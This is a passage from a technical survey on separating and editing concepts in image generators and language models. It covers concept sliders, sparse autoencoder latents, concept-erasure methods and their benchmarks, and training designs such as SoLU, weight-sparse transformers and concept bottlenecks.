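| Combining noise estimates from two prompts | 38% | 0.13 | 3.14 |

The full slider had the fewest side effects and the strongest edit, so its advantage did not come from making weaker edits. However, race was among the attributes that the paired prompts held fixed. The count therefore shows that the method protects listed attributes, but it would miss other changes, such as added glasses. Gandikota and colleagues name the choice of attributes as a limitation and would like to automate it.

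Sliders can also learn from pairs of images, which helps with concepts that are hard to put into words. A slider trained on pairs of faces with small and large eyes increased eye area by 175%, close to the 184% in the training pairs. Two methods that learn a concept from a set of unpaired example images increased it by less than 100%. They also picked up irrelevant features, such as blond hair or blue eyes. Those features are the same in both images of a pair, so they aren't part of the difference the slider learns.

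SliderSpace, a 2025 follow-up from some of the same researchers, works without the user having to name a concept. It generates many images for one prompt, finds the main directions in which their CLIP vectors vary, and trains a slider for each direction. This can reveal variations nobody thought of. But if age and glasses tend to vary together in those images, one slider may well control both.

FLUX.1 Kontext is an image editor built on a diffusion transformer. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains a correction that turns the lights in a scene on or off, then extracts a direction by running the model with the correction at equal positive and negative strengths. Subtracting one run from the other would cancel any side effect that is the same for both signs, such as a general loss of sharpness.

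### What different blocks control

Directions and sliders start from a chosen concept or a few variations. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) looked for many concepts at once in *One-Step is Enough* by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four steps. Its U-Net has eleven cross-attention blocks, and they chose the four that affected the image most. They trained Top-K SAEs with 5,120 latents on what each of these blocks adds to the residual stream. Each SAE treats every position in a 16-by-16 grid as a separate example, so a latent's activations form a map of where its concept appears.

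| Block | Apparent role | Similarity, SAE latents | Similarity, neurons | Change inside ÷ outside the active area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 0.76 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| mid.0 | Unclear, more abstract | 0.70 | 0.67 | 2.1 |
| up.0.0 | Local details | 0.74 | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| up.0.1 | Color, texture and style | 0.73 | 0.66 | 4.7 |

The similarity columns give the CLIP similarity between images that strongly activate the same latent or neuron. Random images scored 0.57, and images from a single prompt scored 0.89. By this measure, the latents were more specific than neurons in every block, though CLIP may underrate the specificity of a texture latent that is active on very different objects.

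The last column compares how much pixels changed inside and outside a latent's active area when the researchers strongly reduced its activation. Latents in the style block had mostly local effects, but those in the composition block changed pixels outside the active area nearly as much as those inside it. Editing a composition latent is therefore likely to have side effects even if it represents a single concept.

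One latent in the composition block has the automatic description "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". We can use it to test our portrait by making the person older while holding this latent at zero. If the glasses disappear and the wrinkles stay, the model represents glasses and wrinkles separately in that block, and the age edit was activating both.

To test latents as editing tools, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise with slightly different prompts, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig instead of a bunny. They located the animals with a segmentation program, found the latents that differed most between the two images, and transferred those latents from one image to the other. They then measured how closely the edited image matched the new prompt and how far it was from the original in LPIPS distance.

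In eight of nine types of edit, SAE latents matched the new prompt better than neurons or plain steering for the same amount of overall change, measured by LPIPS. Plain steering moves the whole difference in activations. The exception was object deletion, where the object sometimes reappeared elsewhere in the picture. The advantage of SAE latents is mainly finer control, because plain steering was also highly effective and the SAE edits approached it as more latents were moved. LPIPS includes the intended change, so it doesn't identify which other concepts an edit altered.

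A diffusion transformer has no narrow innermost layer or shrinking and expanding halves, so these block roles do not carry over directly. Surkov and colleagues trained another SAE on layer 18 of FLUX Schnell, where interventions had large effects. Adding a latent's direction to the output of that layer and all later ones produced recognizable edits, but the paper includes only examples, with no scores.

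### Repeated runs and the right moment to edit

Many generators, as described earlier, run the denoiser twice per timestep and use *e*₀ + *w*(*e*₁ − *e*₀), where *e*₁ is the noise estimate with the prompt and *e*₀ the one without it. Suppose an edit would change either estimate by δ:

- Editing both runs changes the result by only δ.
- Editing only the run with the prompt changes it by *w*δ.
- Adding the direction in the run with the prompt and subtracting it in the other changes the result by (2*w* − 1)δ.

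With *w* = 7.5, these are 1, 7.5 and 14 times δ. Surkov and colleagues saw this effect with a latent for tiger texture in the ordinary Stable Diffusion XL. When they added it in both runs, the texture was invisible even at double strength, and the third option worked best. A failed edit may therefore be due more to where someone applied it than to the latent.

The timestep also matters. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step process in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To label the latents, they ran object detection and segmentation programs on finished images and checked which objects covered the places where each latent was active. With these labels, they could use activations from the first step to predict roughly where the objects in a prompt would appear,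 even though the model's estimate of the finished image still showed nothing recognizable.

They then tried to confine an object to one quarter of the image by adding its latents' directions there and subtracting them everywhere else. This worked early in the process but not later. In the middle steps, adding a style latent everywhere changed the style but not the composition. In the final steps, only small texture details could still change.

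This fits with what Surkov and colleagues found, although their SAEs worked at many timesteps after training on a single one. A latent can keep its meaning throughout generation but lose its influence once the aspect of the image it controls is fixed. They also found that latents in the style block began to take effect later than those in the composition block.

For the portrait, this suggests starting the age edit after the layout of the face has settled, when wrinkles can still form but glasses are less likely to appear. Gandikota and colleagues similarly leave the slider off for the first steps, which preserves more of the image's structure but weakens the edit. *FreeSliders* (2025), which offers sliders without training and extends them to audio and video, describes the same delayed start for its Concept Sliders baseline. A late start would not help if the image was already going to include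 glasses, and it limits the changes in face shape that make age convincing.

Newer SAEs differ in how they handle time. *TIDE* (2025), for diffusion transformers, rescales and shifts the activations according to the timestep before encoding them. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a single dictionary for several U-Net blocks and all timesteps. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) covers Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a diffusion transformer, DiT-XL/2. A shared dictionary lets researchers follow one latent from noise to finished image. With separate dictionaries, they first have to match latents across dictionaries, which is difficult because even two SAEs trained on the same data learn partly different latents.

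### Aligning latents with labelled concepts

SAE latents may not match the concepts a user wants to edit. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) add labels after training the SAE, which has 65,536 latents and takes activations from the innermost layer of a U-Net that generates faces. For each concept, they use 1,000 images to train a linear map from the latents to a change in the activations, with a loss that rewards edited images for matching a text such as "young person". They then keep the latent with the largest weights and use it to edit images during the noisier half of the generation process.

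They measure side effects with the editing precision ratio:

EPR = average change in the target attribute / average change in all other attributes

The changes are absolute differences in the outputs of attribute classifiers. These are the averages for 32 faces:

| Method | Smiling | Young |
|---|---|---|
| CASL | 4.47 | 1.82 |
| Kwon and colleagues' method | 3.20 | 1.69 |
| SwiftEdit (edits from a text prompt) | 3.36 | 1.54 |
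| Concept Sliders | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Reconstruction with no edit | 0.68 | 0.77 |

CASL also had the highest ratio for the other three concepts. For "young", however, it leads Kwon and colleagues' method by only 0.13, while the scores have a standard deviation of more than 1.1. With 32 faces, that difference could easily be chance. The Concept Sliders result is hard to compare because the sliders ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a general image generator, and the listed setup has only one pair of prompts per concept, apparently without the extra pairs that hold other attributes fixed.

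The ratio can also hide the problem in our example because it averages the side effects. The face collection has labels for 40 attributes. If an age edit changed glasses as much as age and left the other 38 alone, the average side effect would be 1/39 of the intended change, giving an excellent EPR of 39. Someone who cares about glasses needs to see that change separately, as in Haas and colleagues' results.

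He and colleagues found that the single best latent for "young" identified young faces with 65.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Using 16 latents raised the accuracy to 85.5%. But the EPR fell when they edited smiles with more than one latent. Mueller and colleagues' SAEs for language models also spread each concept over many latents.

CASL's edits are also weaker evidence about the latents than they seem. CASL adds a direction from the trained linear map, not from the SAE's decoder. A successful edit therefore shows that training produced a good steering direction for that latent to switch on, but not that the latent's own decoder direction has the same effect. Editing the same faces with the decoder direction would test that.

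## Removing one concept from an image generator without damaging others

Removing a concept requires stricter separation than editing an image. Someone making a portrait look older may tolerate an edit that also adds glasses. After a concept is removed, the generator must no longer draw it, however the prompt is worded, but must still draw everything else, including things that closely resemble it.

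Developers mostly want to remove sexual images and the styles of living artists. Filtering the training data requires training the model again and may not work. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, counted images with exposed body parts on 4,703 test prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796, and version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on filtered data, produced 417. Altering a finished model takes much less compute. None of the methods below has a guarantee like the one LEACE gives for linear readouts in language models, so researchers judge them by the images the altered models generate.

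### Training the model away from a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that stopped a generator from drawing horses only when the prompt named them, comes from the same paper. It trains a copy of the denoising network against the original. Let *e*(*c*) be the original's noise estimate for a prompt *c* that names the target, and *e*₀ its estimate without a prompt. Training minimizes the squared difference between the copy's estimate for *c* and

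*e*₀ − η (*e*(*c*) − *e*₀)

where η sets the strength. This is the usual formula for exaggerating a prompt with its sign reversed, so the copy learns to move away from whatever the prompt would have contributed. ESD needs no photographs, because the copy generates the half-finished images and the original supplies the targets.

The loss covers only the target prompt and doesn't protect other concepts, related or not, which *CRCE* (2025) calls the method's key limitation. Training can therefore change weights that other prompts also use. In a test on ten easily distinguished classes, removing French horns cut the share of French horn images that a classifier recognized from 99.6% to 0.4%. But the share for the other nine classes also fell, from 75.8% to 49.4%, even though none of them is a musical instrument. Removing churches was less effective. The model sometimes dropped the crosses but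 kept the buildings, and the classifier still recognized 54.2% of the images as churches, compared with 73.8% before.

The damage also depends on which weights ESD trains. When Gandikota and colleagues trained only the cross-attention weights, Van Gogh's style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles hardly changed. Training the other weights instead removed parts of his style from many artists' pictures. They recommend training the cross-attention weights to remove an artist's style, and the other weights to remove nudity, which a model may generate even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

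A larger η removes more of the target concept but also damages other concepts more. With η at 1, 3 and 10, ESD removed 83%, 88% and 92% of nudity, while the accuracy of a classifier on pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7%, 14% and 34%. Raising η from 3 to 10 therefore removed only four more percentage points of nudity but more than doubled the loss in accuracy.

### Solving for new weights in one step

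Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced training with a formula. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes only the cross-attention matrices that turn the prompt's text vectors into keys and values. The user supplies a list *E* of concepts to edit, each with a replacement (such as "art" for an artist's name), and a list *P* of concepts to preserve. For an original matrix *W*₀, UCE finds the new matrix *W* that minimizes

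Σ ‖*Wc*ᵢ − *W*₀*c*ᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖*Wc*ⱼ − *W*₀*c*ⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over *E* and the second over *P*. *c*ᵢ is the text vector of a concept to edit, *c*ᵢ* is the vector of its replacement, and *c*ⱼ is the vector of a concept to preserve. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the whole edit takes less than a minute.

We can work out where the damage comes from. Suppose *E* contains one concept with a text vector *c* of length one, *P* is empty, and a tiny penalty discourages unnecessary changes to *W*. The edit shifts the target's output by *d* = *W*₀*c** − *W*₀*c*. Any other word, with text vector *z*, then shifts by

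(*c*·*z*) *d*

so a word suffers in proportion to the overlap between its vector and the target's. Take made-up vectors of (1, 0) for "horse", (0.8, 0.6) for "donkey" and (0.8, −0.6) for "zebra". The table gives each word's shift as a multiple of *d*.

| Preserve list | Horse | Donkey | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Donkey | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Donkey and zebra | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

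Protecting "donkey" while removing "horse" doubles the damage to "zebra", which is not on the list of protected concepts. Protecting both "donkey" and "zebra" leaves "horse" less than half removed, because the three concepts' vectors lie in a plane and cannot all move independently.

Real text vectors have more room, with 768 entries in early versions of Stable Diffusion, but a long list of concepts can still use it up. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and put the rest on the preserve list. They then used CLIP to score how well the model's images matched ordinary captions. The score fell from 31.3 for the original model to 30.1 after erasing 100 artists and 21.1 after erasing 500. Because the 1,000 names outnumber the 768 entries, the solution is probably always a compromise, and each artist moved to the erase list pulls it further from the original model.

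The choice of replacement also matters, because it determines *d*. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared seven kinds of replacement, including synonyms, related concepts, unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. Closely related concepts preserved the rest of the model best. This may be because a replacement close to the target makes *d* small, which reduces the spillover in the formula.

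On the ten classes from the ESD test, UCE was better than ESD at both removing the target class and retaining the others, even without a preserve list. The measure was the average percentage of images that the classifier recognized.

| Model | Removed class | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| ESD (weights outside cross-attention) | 12.6 | 63.2 |
| UCE | 2.6 | 79.8 |

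These classes include a fish, a golf ball and a garbage truck, whose text vectors presumably overlap little, so the test is easy for UCE. Later variants try to limit the change. One edits only the layers most responsible for the target, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) computes a sparse matrix. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), such edits still differ in how well they isolate their targets.

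### Suppressing latents while the model runs

With an SAE, researchers can leave the generator's weights alone. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained SAEs on the output of cross-attention blocks in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with one block for objects and another for styles. To find the latents for a concept, they compute at each timestep

score of latent *i* = *i*'s share of all latent activation on images with the concept − its share on images without it

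and select the latents with the highest scores. Whenever such a latent is more active than its average, they replace its activation *f*ᵢ with

*f*ᵢ′ = γ *m*ᵢ *f*ᵢ

where *m*ᵢ is its average activation on images with the concept and γ is negative. With γ = −1, *m*ᵢ = 2 and *f*ᵢ = 3, the new activation is −6. The method therefore goes beyond switching the latent off and actively subtracts its direction. This may be necessary because other latents, and the part of the activation vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct, can also contain some of the concept.

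Choosing latents by this score does little to protect closely related concepts. Suppose a latent for furry pets has a 4% share on images of dogs, the same on images of cats, and none on 18 other kinds of object. Its average share on images without dogs is then 4%/19, or about 0.2%, so its score for dogs is 3.8%. That is nearly as high as the 4% score of a latent that responds only to dogs, but suppressing the furry-pet latent would also remove cats.

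*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) uses labels to gather each concept into a single latent. The method starts from a trained SAE, assigns each concept the latent with the highest score, and continues training with an extra loss that rewards activation of this latent when its concept is present. Another term penalizes correlations between object latents and style latents. For "flowers", the best latent's score rose from 0.017 to 0.040. Removing a concept then involves only one latent, so finding good settings took 7 trials per concept instead of 210.

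In DCI terms, the extra loss mainly improves completeness, while preserving neighboring concepts depends on disentanglement. The loss rewards the dog latent for responding to dogs, but the only penalty for responding to cats is a general one on activity. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar objects still interfere with each other, and consider this a challenge for any removal method.

El Harzli and colleagues built a supervised SAE for text vectors in which each concept has its own ten latents, so setting those latents to zero removes the concept from the prompt. The denoiser can still add the concept to the image unprompted. Their evidence is mostly visual inspection and is hard to compare with the evidence for the other methods.

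### Dogs in cartoon style, dogs in ink art

Removing a combination of an object and a style is harder than removing either one alone. For example, someone may want to remove cartoon dogs but keep ink-art dogs and cartoon flowers. If an SAE has one latent for dogs and another for cartoons, suppressing either one removes too much. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tried this removal with SAeUron in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* and found that it also degraded cartoon flowers.

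Their own method, SAEParate, adds a contrastive loss, which compares whole patterns of latent activity. For each training image *i*, they average the latents over the places that attend most to the words for the concept, and scale the result to length one to get a vector *u*ᵢ. The loss for an image *i* and another image *j* of the same concept is

−log [ exp(*u*ᵢ·*u*ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*u*ᵢ·*u*ₖ/τ) ]

with τ = 0.07, where the sum runs over all images in the batch except *i*. It is low when *i* resembles *j* much more than it resembles images of other concepts. To separate combinations, only images that match in both object and style count as the same concept. Images that match in just one, such as a dog in ink art, count four times in the sum.

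Suppose a cartoon dog has a similarity of 0.9 with another cartoon dog and 0.8 with an ink-art dog. If we ignore all other images, the loss is 0.67 (it would be 0.21 without the extra weight). Lowering the second similarity to 0.5 reduces the loss to 0.01. Training therefore pushes the cartoon and ink-art images apart even though both show dogs.

After this training, the latents selected for different objects no longer overlapped, and combinations shared far fewer latents than before. But this is weak evidence of how the generator itself stores dogs and cartoons, because the labels trained the SAE to treat each combination as a separate concept, whether or not the generator does. Kim and colleagues also gave the encoder an extra nonlinear layer, which raised removal of single objects from 74% to 95%. Such an encoder may extract features that the model cannot, a risk that Bricken and colleagues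 had avoided. The separation also made reconstruction less accurate, with the variance left unexplained by the SAE rising from 17% to 22% in a smaller training run.

One could also keep separate latents for dogs and cartoons and suppress the dog latent only when the cartoon latent is active. The sparse autoencoder's code would then be closer to compositional.

### Removal and retention on one benchmark

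*UnlearnCanvas* (2024) is a benchmark that covers 20 objects and 50 styles and includes a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on all of them. After removing one concept, researchers generate images from prompts such as "An image of dogs in Cartoon style" and classify them. Removal is the percentage of images generated for the target that the classifier no longer recognizes as the target. Retention is the classifier's accuracy on the other concepts. SalUn, one of the methods, fine-tunes only the weights most relevant to the target. These are the scores for removing objects, as Kim and colleagues list them.

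| Method | Removal | Retention of other objects | Retention of styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| SAeUron | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| SAEParate | 95.2 | 95.9 | 94.3 |

UCE looked almost free of side effects on the ten-class test, but here it has the worst retention in the table. It damaged styles even more than other objects, so similarity to the target cannot fully explain the damage. Its images also had by far the worst general quality score, which suggests that the edit harmed the model as a whole. SalUn also changes the model's weights but caused less damage.

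Cywiński and Deja reported SAeUron scores of 84.2, 90.1 and 76.8 for the same three columns, while Cassano and colleagues got 87.2, 85.6 and 74.1 with the published code. The run that removed more also retained less, so the differences may partly reflect different choices of suppression strength. A difference of a few points between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one separates concepts better.

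Removing styles was easier for the SAE methods, which all scored above 95 on removal and above 98 on both kinds of retention. The methods' scores differed much more when the target combined an object and a style. The style and object consistency scores cover prompts that share only the style or only the object with the target.

| Method | Removal | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated prompts |
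|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.4 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 84.4 |
| UCE | 76.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 35.4 |
| SAeUron | 63.0 | 17.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0 | 59.6 | 11.2 | 54.6 |
| SAEParate | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 98.8 |

ESD's row illustrates entanglement, since most unrelated images stayed intact but nearly all the close neighbors were lost. SAEParate's lead is too large for settings to explain, but the comparison favors it because its SAE learned from labels for the same combinations used in the test, while ESD received only a prompt. SAEmnesia was not designed for combinations, and Kim and colleagues adapted it themselves.

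When its SAE was trained on only half of the styles, SAEParate removed 97% of those styles but only 73% of the rest, compared with 51% of the rest for SAeUron. In a preliminary test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer, SAEParate had a higher removal rate than SAeUron (72% versus 43%) but a lower retention rate (60% versus 71%).

Suppression strength has the same kind of effect as η in ESD. When Kim and colleagues used one strength for all combinations and raised it from 1 to 11, removal rose from about 61% to 97%, while the two consistency scores fell from 88% to 83–84%. This is a much better trade-off than ESD's for nudity, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

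Removal scores need to be read alongside retention scores, because an unrecognizable image also counts as a successful removal. Kim and colleagues used SAeUron to remove five objects one after another. By the end, removal was at least 97% for each object, but retention had fallen from 98% to 5%, so the model was drawing almost nothing recognizable. In the same test, SAEParate retained 88%, with removal between 67% and 98%. In a similar test by Cassano and colleagues with nine objects, SAeUron retained 48% and SAEmnesia retained 61%, so SAeUron's drop to 5% probably depends on the objects and settings.

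Removed concepts can sometimes be recovered, so a high removal score does not prove that the removal is permanent. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) examines such recovery.

### Who counts as a neighbor

UnlearnCanvas's retention score weights all the other objects equally, however similar they are to the removed one. If removing dogs also removed cats but left the other 18 objects intact, retention would still be 18/19, or 94.7%. That is higher than SAEmnesia's average and only slightly below SAEParate's.

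Other benchmarks use concepts similar to the target as neighbors. In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), removing "cat" should also remove kittens, tabbies and British shorthairs but leave lynxes, tigers and panthers intact, with houses and hot-air balloons as unrelated controls. The paper found significant damage to similar concepts, especially those entangled with the target. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) also found more damage to concepts that were more similar to the target. In its test with cups as the target and wine glasses as the neighbor, RECE, another closed-form method, removed cups most effectively but preserved wine glasses less well than UCE.

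Kim and colleagues tested particularly similar concepts by trying to remove golden retrievers while keeping 13 other dog breeds. SAEParate removed all the golden retrievers and retained 77% of the other breeds, while SAeUron retained only 33%. On UnlearnCanvas, SAEParate retained 96% of other objects.

Testing only concepts close in meaning to the erased one can miss some of the damage. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, most erasures affected only a few concepts, but "bell cote" (a small housing for church bells) and "oboe" were damaged whichever concept the researchers erased. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) found that some methods for erasing Van Gogh also affected pictures of churches. A good benchmark would therefore need to include both closely related concepts and a broad sample of others.

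### Concepts that overlap by definition

Some removals fail because the request is contradictory. UnlearnCanvas includes "Flame" among its objects and "On Fire" among its styles. If pictures in that style show flames, as the name suggests, no method can remove every flame and keep the style. "Flowers" and "Blossom Season" may pose the same problem. A perfect score would then be impossible, or would depend on which images the classifier labels as flames.

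Artists' styles are similarly hard to isolate. Suppose all of a painter's known works show cottages at dusk with glowing windows. Someone who removes the style presumably wants to keep cottages, dusk and lit windows, but a picture that combines them may still look like the painter's work. Since the brushwork and the subject always occur together, no one can tell from the training images how much of the style lies in each.

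Objects can also overlap in this way. A horse looks much like a zebra with a plain coat, so a generator that still draws zebras and plain coats well has kept most of what it needs to draw a horse. Removing a single concept is therefore less effective in models that are better at combining concepts.

People do not agree on exact boundaries between styles. In the ESD study, 13 participants looked at five real works by an artist, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another picture was by the same artist. Real works by that artist averaged 3.85, real works by a similar artist 3.16, and the original model's imitations 3.21. After ESD, the imitations averaged 1.12, so participants found them much less like the artist's work than the similar artist's pictures were. That may be a larger change than is needed to stop imitation.

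## Training models whose concepts stay separate

The methods so far try to separate concepts after training has mixed them. Developers can instead change the training so that concepts mix less. But if superposition lets a model hold more features than it has dimensions, preventing it should make the model less capable.

### An activation function that favors single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in a transformer's MLP blocks with

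SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Softmax turns the values in a layer into positive weights that sum to one, with much larger weights for larger values. SoLU multiplies each value by its softmax weight. For example, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have equal length, but the first uses one neuron and the second uses four. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its original length. Because SoLU weakens features spread across several neurons much more than features with their own neuron, it favors aligning features with neurons during training.

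With this change alone, neurons seemed much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding a LayerNorm step, which rescales each vector to a standard size, after the activation function closed the gap. Models with up to 64 layers and 50 billion weights then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

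To measure interpretability, evaluators spent a minute or two reading texts that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

| Model size | Interpretable, ordinary model | Interpretable, SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
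| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The evaluators judged 60 neurons per model, so the gap at 64 layers amounts to about five neurons and could be chance.

LayerNorm may also bring back mixed features. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread across many neurons, but if no stronger feature is active, LayerNorm enlarges it again. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand texts for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it. The evaluators could not have noticed this, because they saw only strong activations from before LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure, since a neuron can seem to respond to one feature when strongly active but still respond to several when weakly active.

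### Removing most of the connections

Bricken and colleagues found that their neurons stayed polysemantic even with only one active at a time, so making activations sparser has its limits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the weights sparse instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

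When most of a transformer's weights are zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them. The zeros also make those coordinates special, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it when every unit outside the circuit was held at its average value. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

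The circuit for quotation marks is simple enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first MLP block activates on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. These components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

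Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, which it did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistakes.

Gao and colleagues plotted pretraining loss against circuit size to show the trade-off between capability and interpretability. These changes moved a model along the curve or off it:

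| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total number of weights | Worse | Smaller |
| More weights in total, same number of nonzero ones | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Usually larger |

At any given size, models with smaller circuits are somewhat less capable, but a wider model can have both smaller circuits and greater capability. The researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

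Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. The factor therefore overstates how much sparsity limits what a network can represent. The extra compute is still a serious practical obstacle, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

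Some mixing also remained in the more complex tasks, where concepts were often spread over several units that had other functions too. A little superposition may always be useful, or these models, with only thousands of dimensions, may have been too narrow to avoid it.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models could be interpreted one at a time, which was not true of dense models. This is further evidence of separation, but not at a larger scale.

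A sparse model might also help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model, and back. When they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other type. If this works for larger models, developers could keep the dense model's efficiency, though they would need to check that the sparse model computes in the same way as the dense one.

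### Named units and a leftover channel

In a concept bottleneck, developers choose a list of concepts in advance. The network estimates how strongly each concept is present, then makes its prediction from those estimates. Training requires labels for every concept.

*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds a bottleneck to an already trained image generator by training an autoencoder at an intermediate point. Each yes-or-no concept gets two numbers, such as one for "smiling" and one for "not smiling".

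No list of concepts covers everything in an image or a text. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) argues that generative models therefore also need units that are not assigned to named concepts. But these unnamed units can still encode information about the named concepts. If they also encode "smiling", changing the unit named "smiling" may not remove the smile.

The largest test is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used an automated annotator to label its training text with about 33,700 concepts. Just before the output, the model splits its final activation vector *h* into three parts:

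*h* = *k* + *u* + ε

The vector *k* is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each scaled by its estimated strength. The vector *u* is a similar sum for about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself, and ε is the remainder. The score of each possible next token is a dot product with *h*, so it is exactly the sum of the contributions from *k*, *u* and ε.

The split is exact only because ε is defined as the remainder, so the split itself does not limit what can reach the output. Training has to impose those limits. It penalizes wrong concept estimates and correlations between *k* and *u*, and it randomly blanks some of ε. Removing ε entirely would force everything through the concepts, but in trials with smaller models this reduced capability so much that Madsen and colleagues kept ε.

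They report that the concepts account for 87.6% of the output, using

(|*k* part| + |*u* part|) / (|*k* part| + |*u* part| + |ε part|)

averaged over predictions. This counts unnamed concepts too. If a token's score gets 2 points from named concepts, 5 from unnamed ones and 1 from ε, the result is 87.5%, although named concepts contributed only a quarter of the total.

The penalty on correlations between *k* and *u* also doesn't keep named concepts separate from one another. Madsen and colleagues write that their design "sidesteps superposition by construction" because each concept has its own direction. But 33,700 directions cannot all be perpendicular in a stream with far fewer dimensions (3,840 in a version with 5 billion weights), so some must overlap, even though we know which concept each one belongs to. To save memory, the directions of the unnamed concepts share a space of only 256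 dimensions.

Because of this, suppressing a concept had a side effect. Subtracting the direction for academic and commercial publishing made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The researchers solved this by lowering only the scores of words that the concept promotes.

Separation can also get worse during training. In smaller runs, the correlation between *k* and *u* fell as compute increased. In Steerling's main training run, it rose sharply in the final third, when the model had to predict more heavily masked text and relied more on its own concept estimates and less on the labels. Further training with a revised penalty reduced the correlation measure from 1.91 to 1.55.

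Knowing a concept's direction was not enough to control it reliably either. When the researchers added concept directions to the stream after the main training run, about a third of the less frequent concepts never became active in the bottleneck. A later trial included short training phases with added directions, which raised ratings under steering from 0.99 to 1.14 out of 2 for text quality and from 1.21 to 1.24 for the target concept's presence. Benchmark scores hardly changed.

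Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six older open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The models also differ in data and architecture, so the gap does not measure the bottleneck's effect on performance. In smaller runs with and without the concept module, which are a better comparison, loss fell at least as quickly with compute when the module was included.

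That suggests the performance penalty does not grow with scale, but part of the effect is an artifact of the module's share of the weights, which falls from about 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks as model size increases. The largest of these runs also used only about 1/250 of Steerling's compute.

### Controlling which weights learn from which data

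*Gradient Routing* (2024) confines what a model learns from chosen data to chosen weights. Ordinary training computes a gradient, which indicates how changing each weight would affect the error, and updates the weights accordingly. Gradient routing blocks or scales parts of the gradient depending on the data. For the output *h* of one region of the network, this amounts to

*h*′ = *m* · *h* + (1 − *m*) · stop(*h*)

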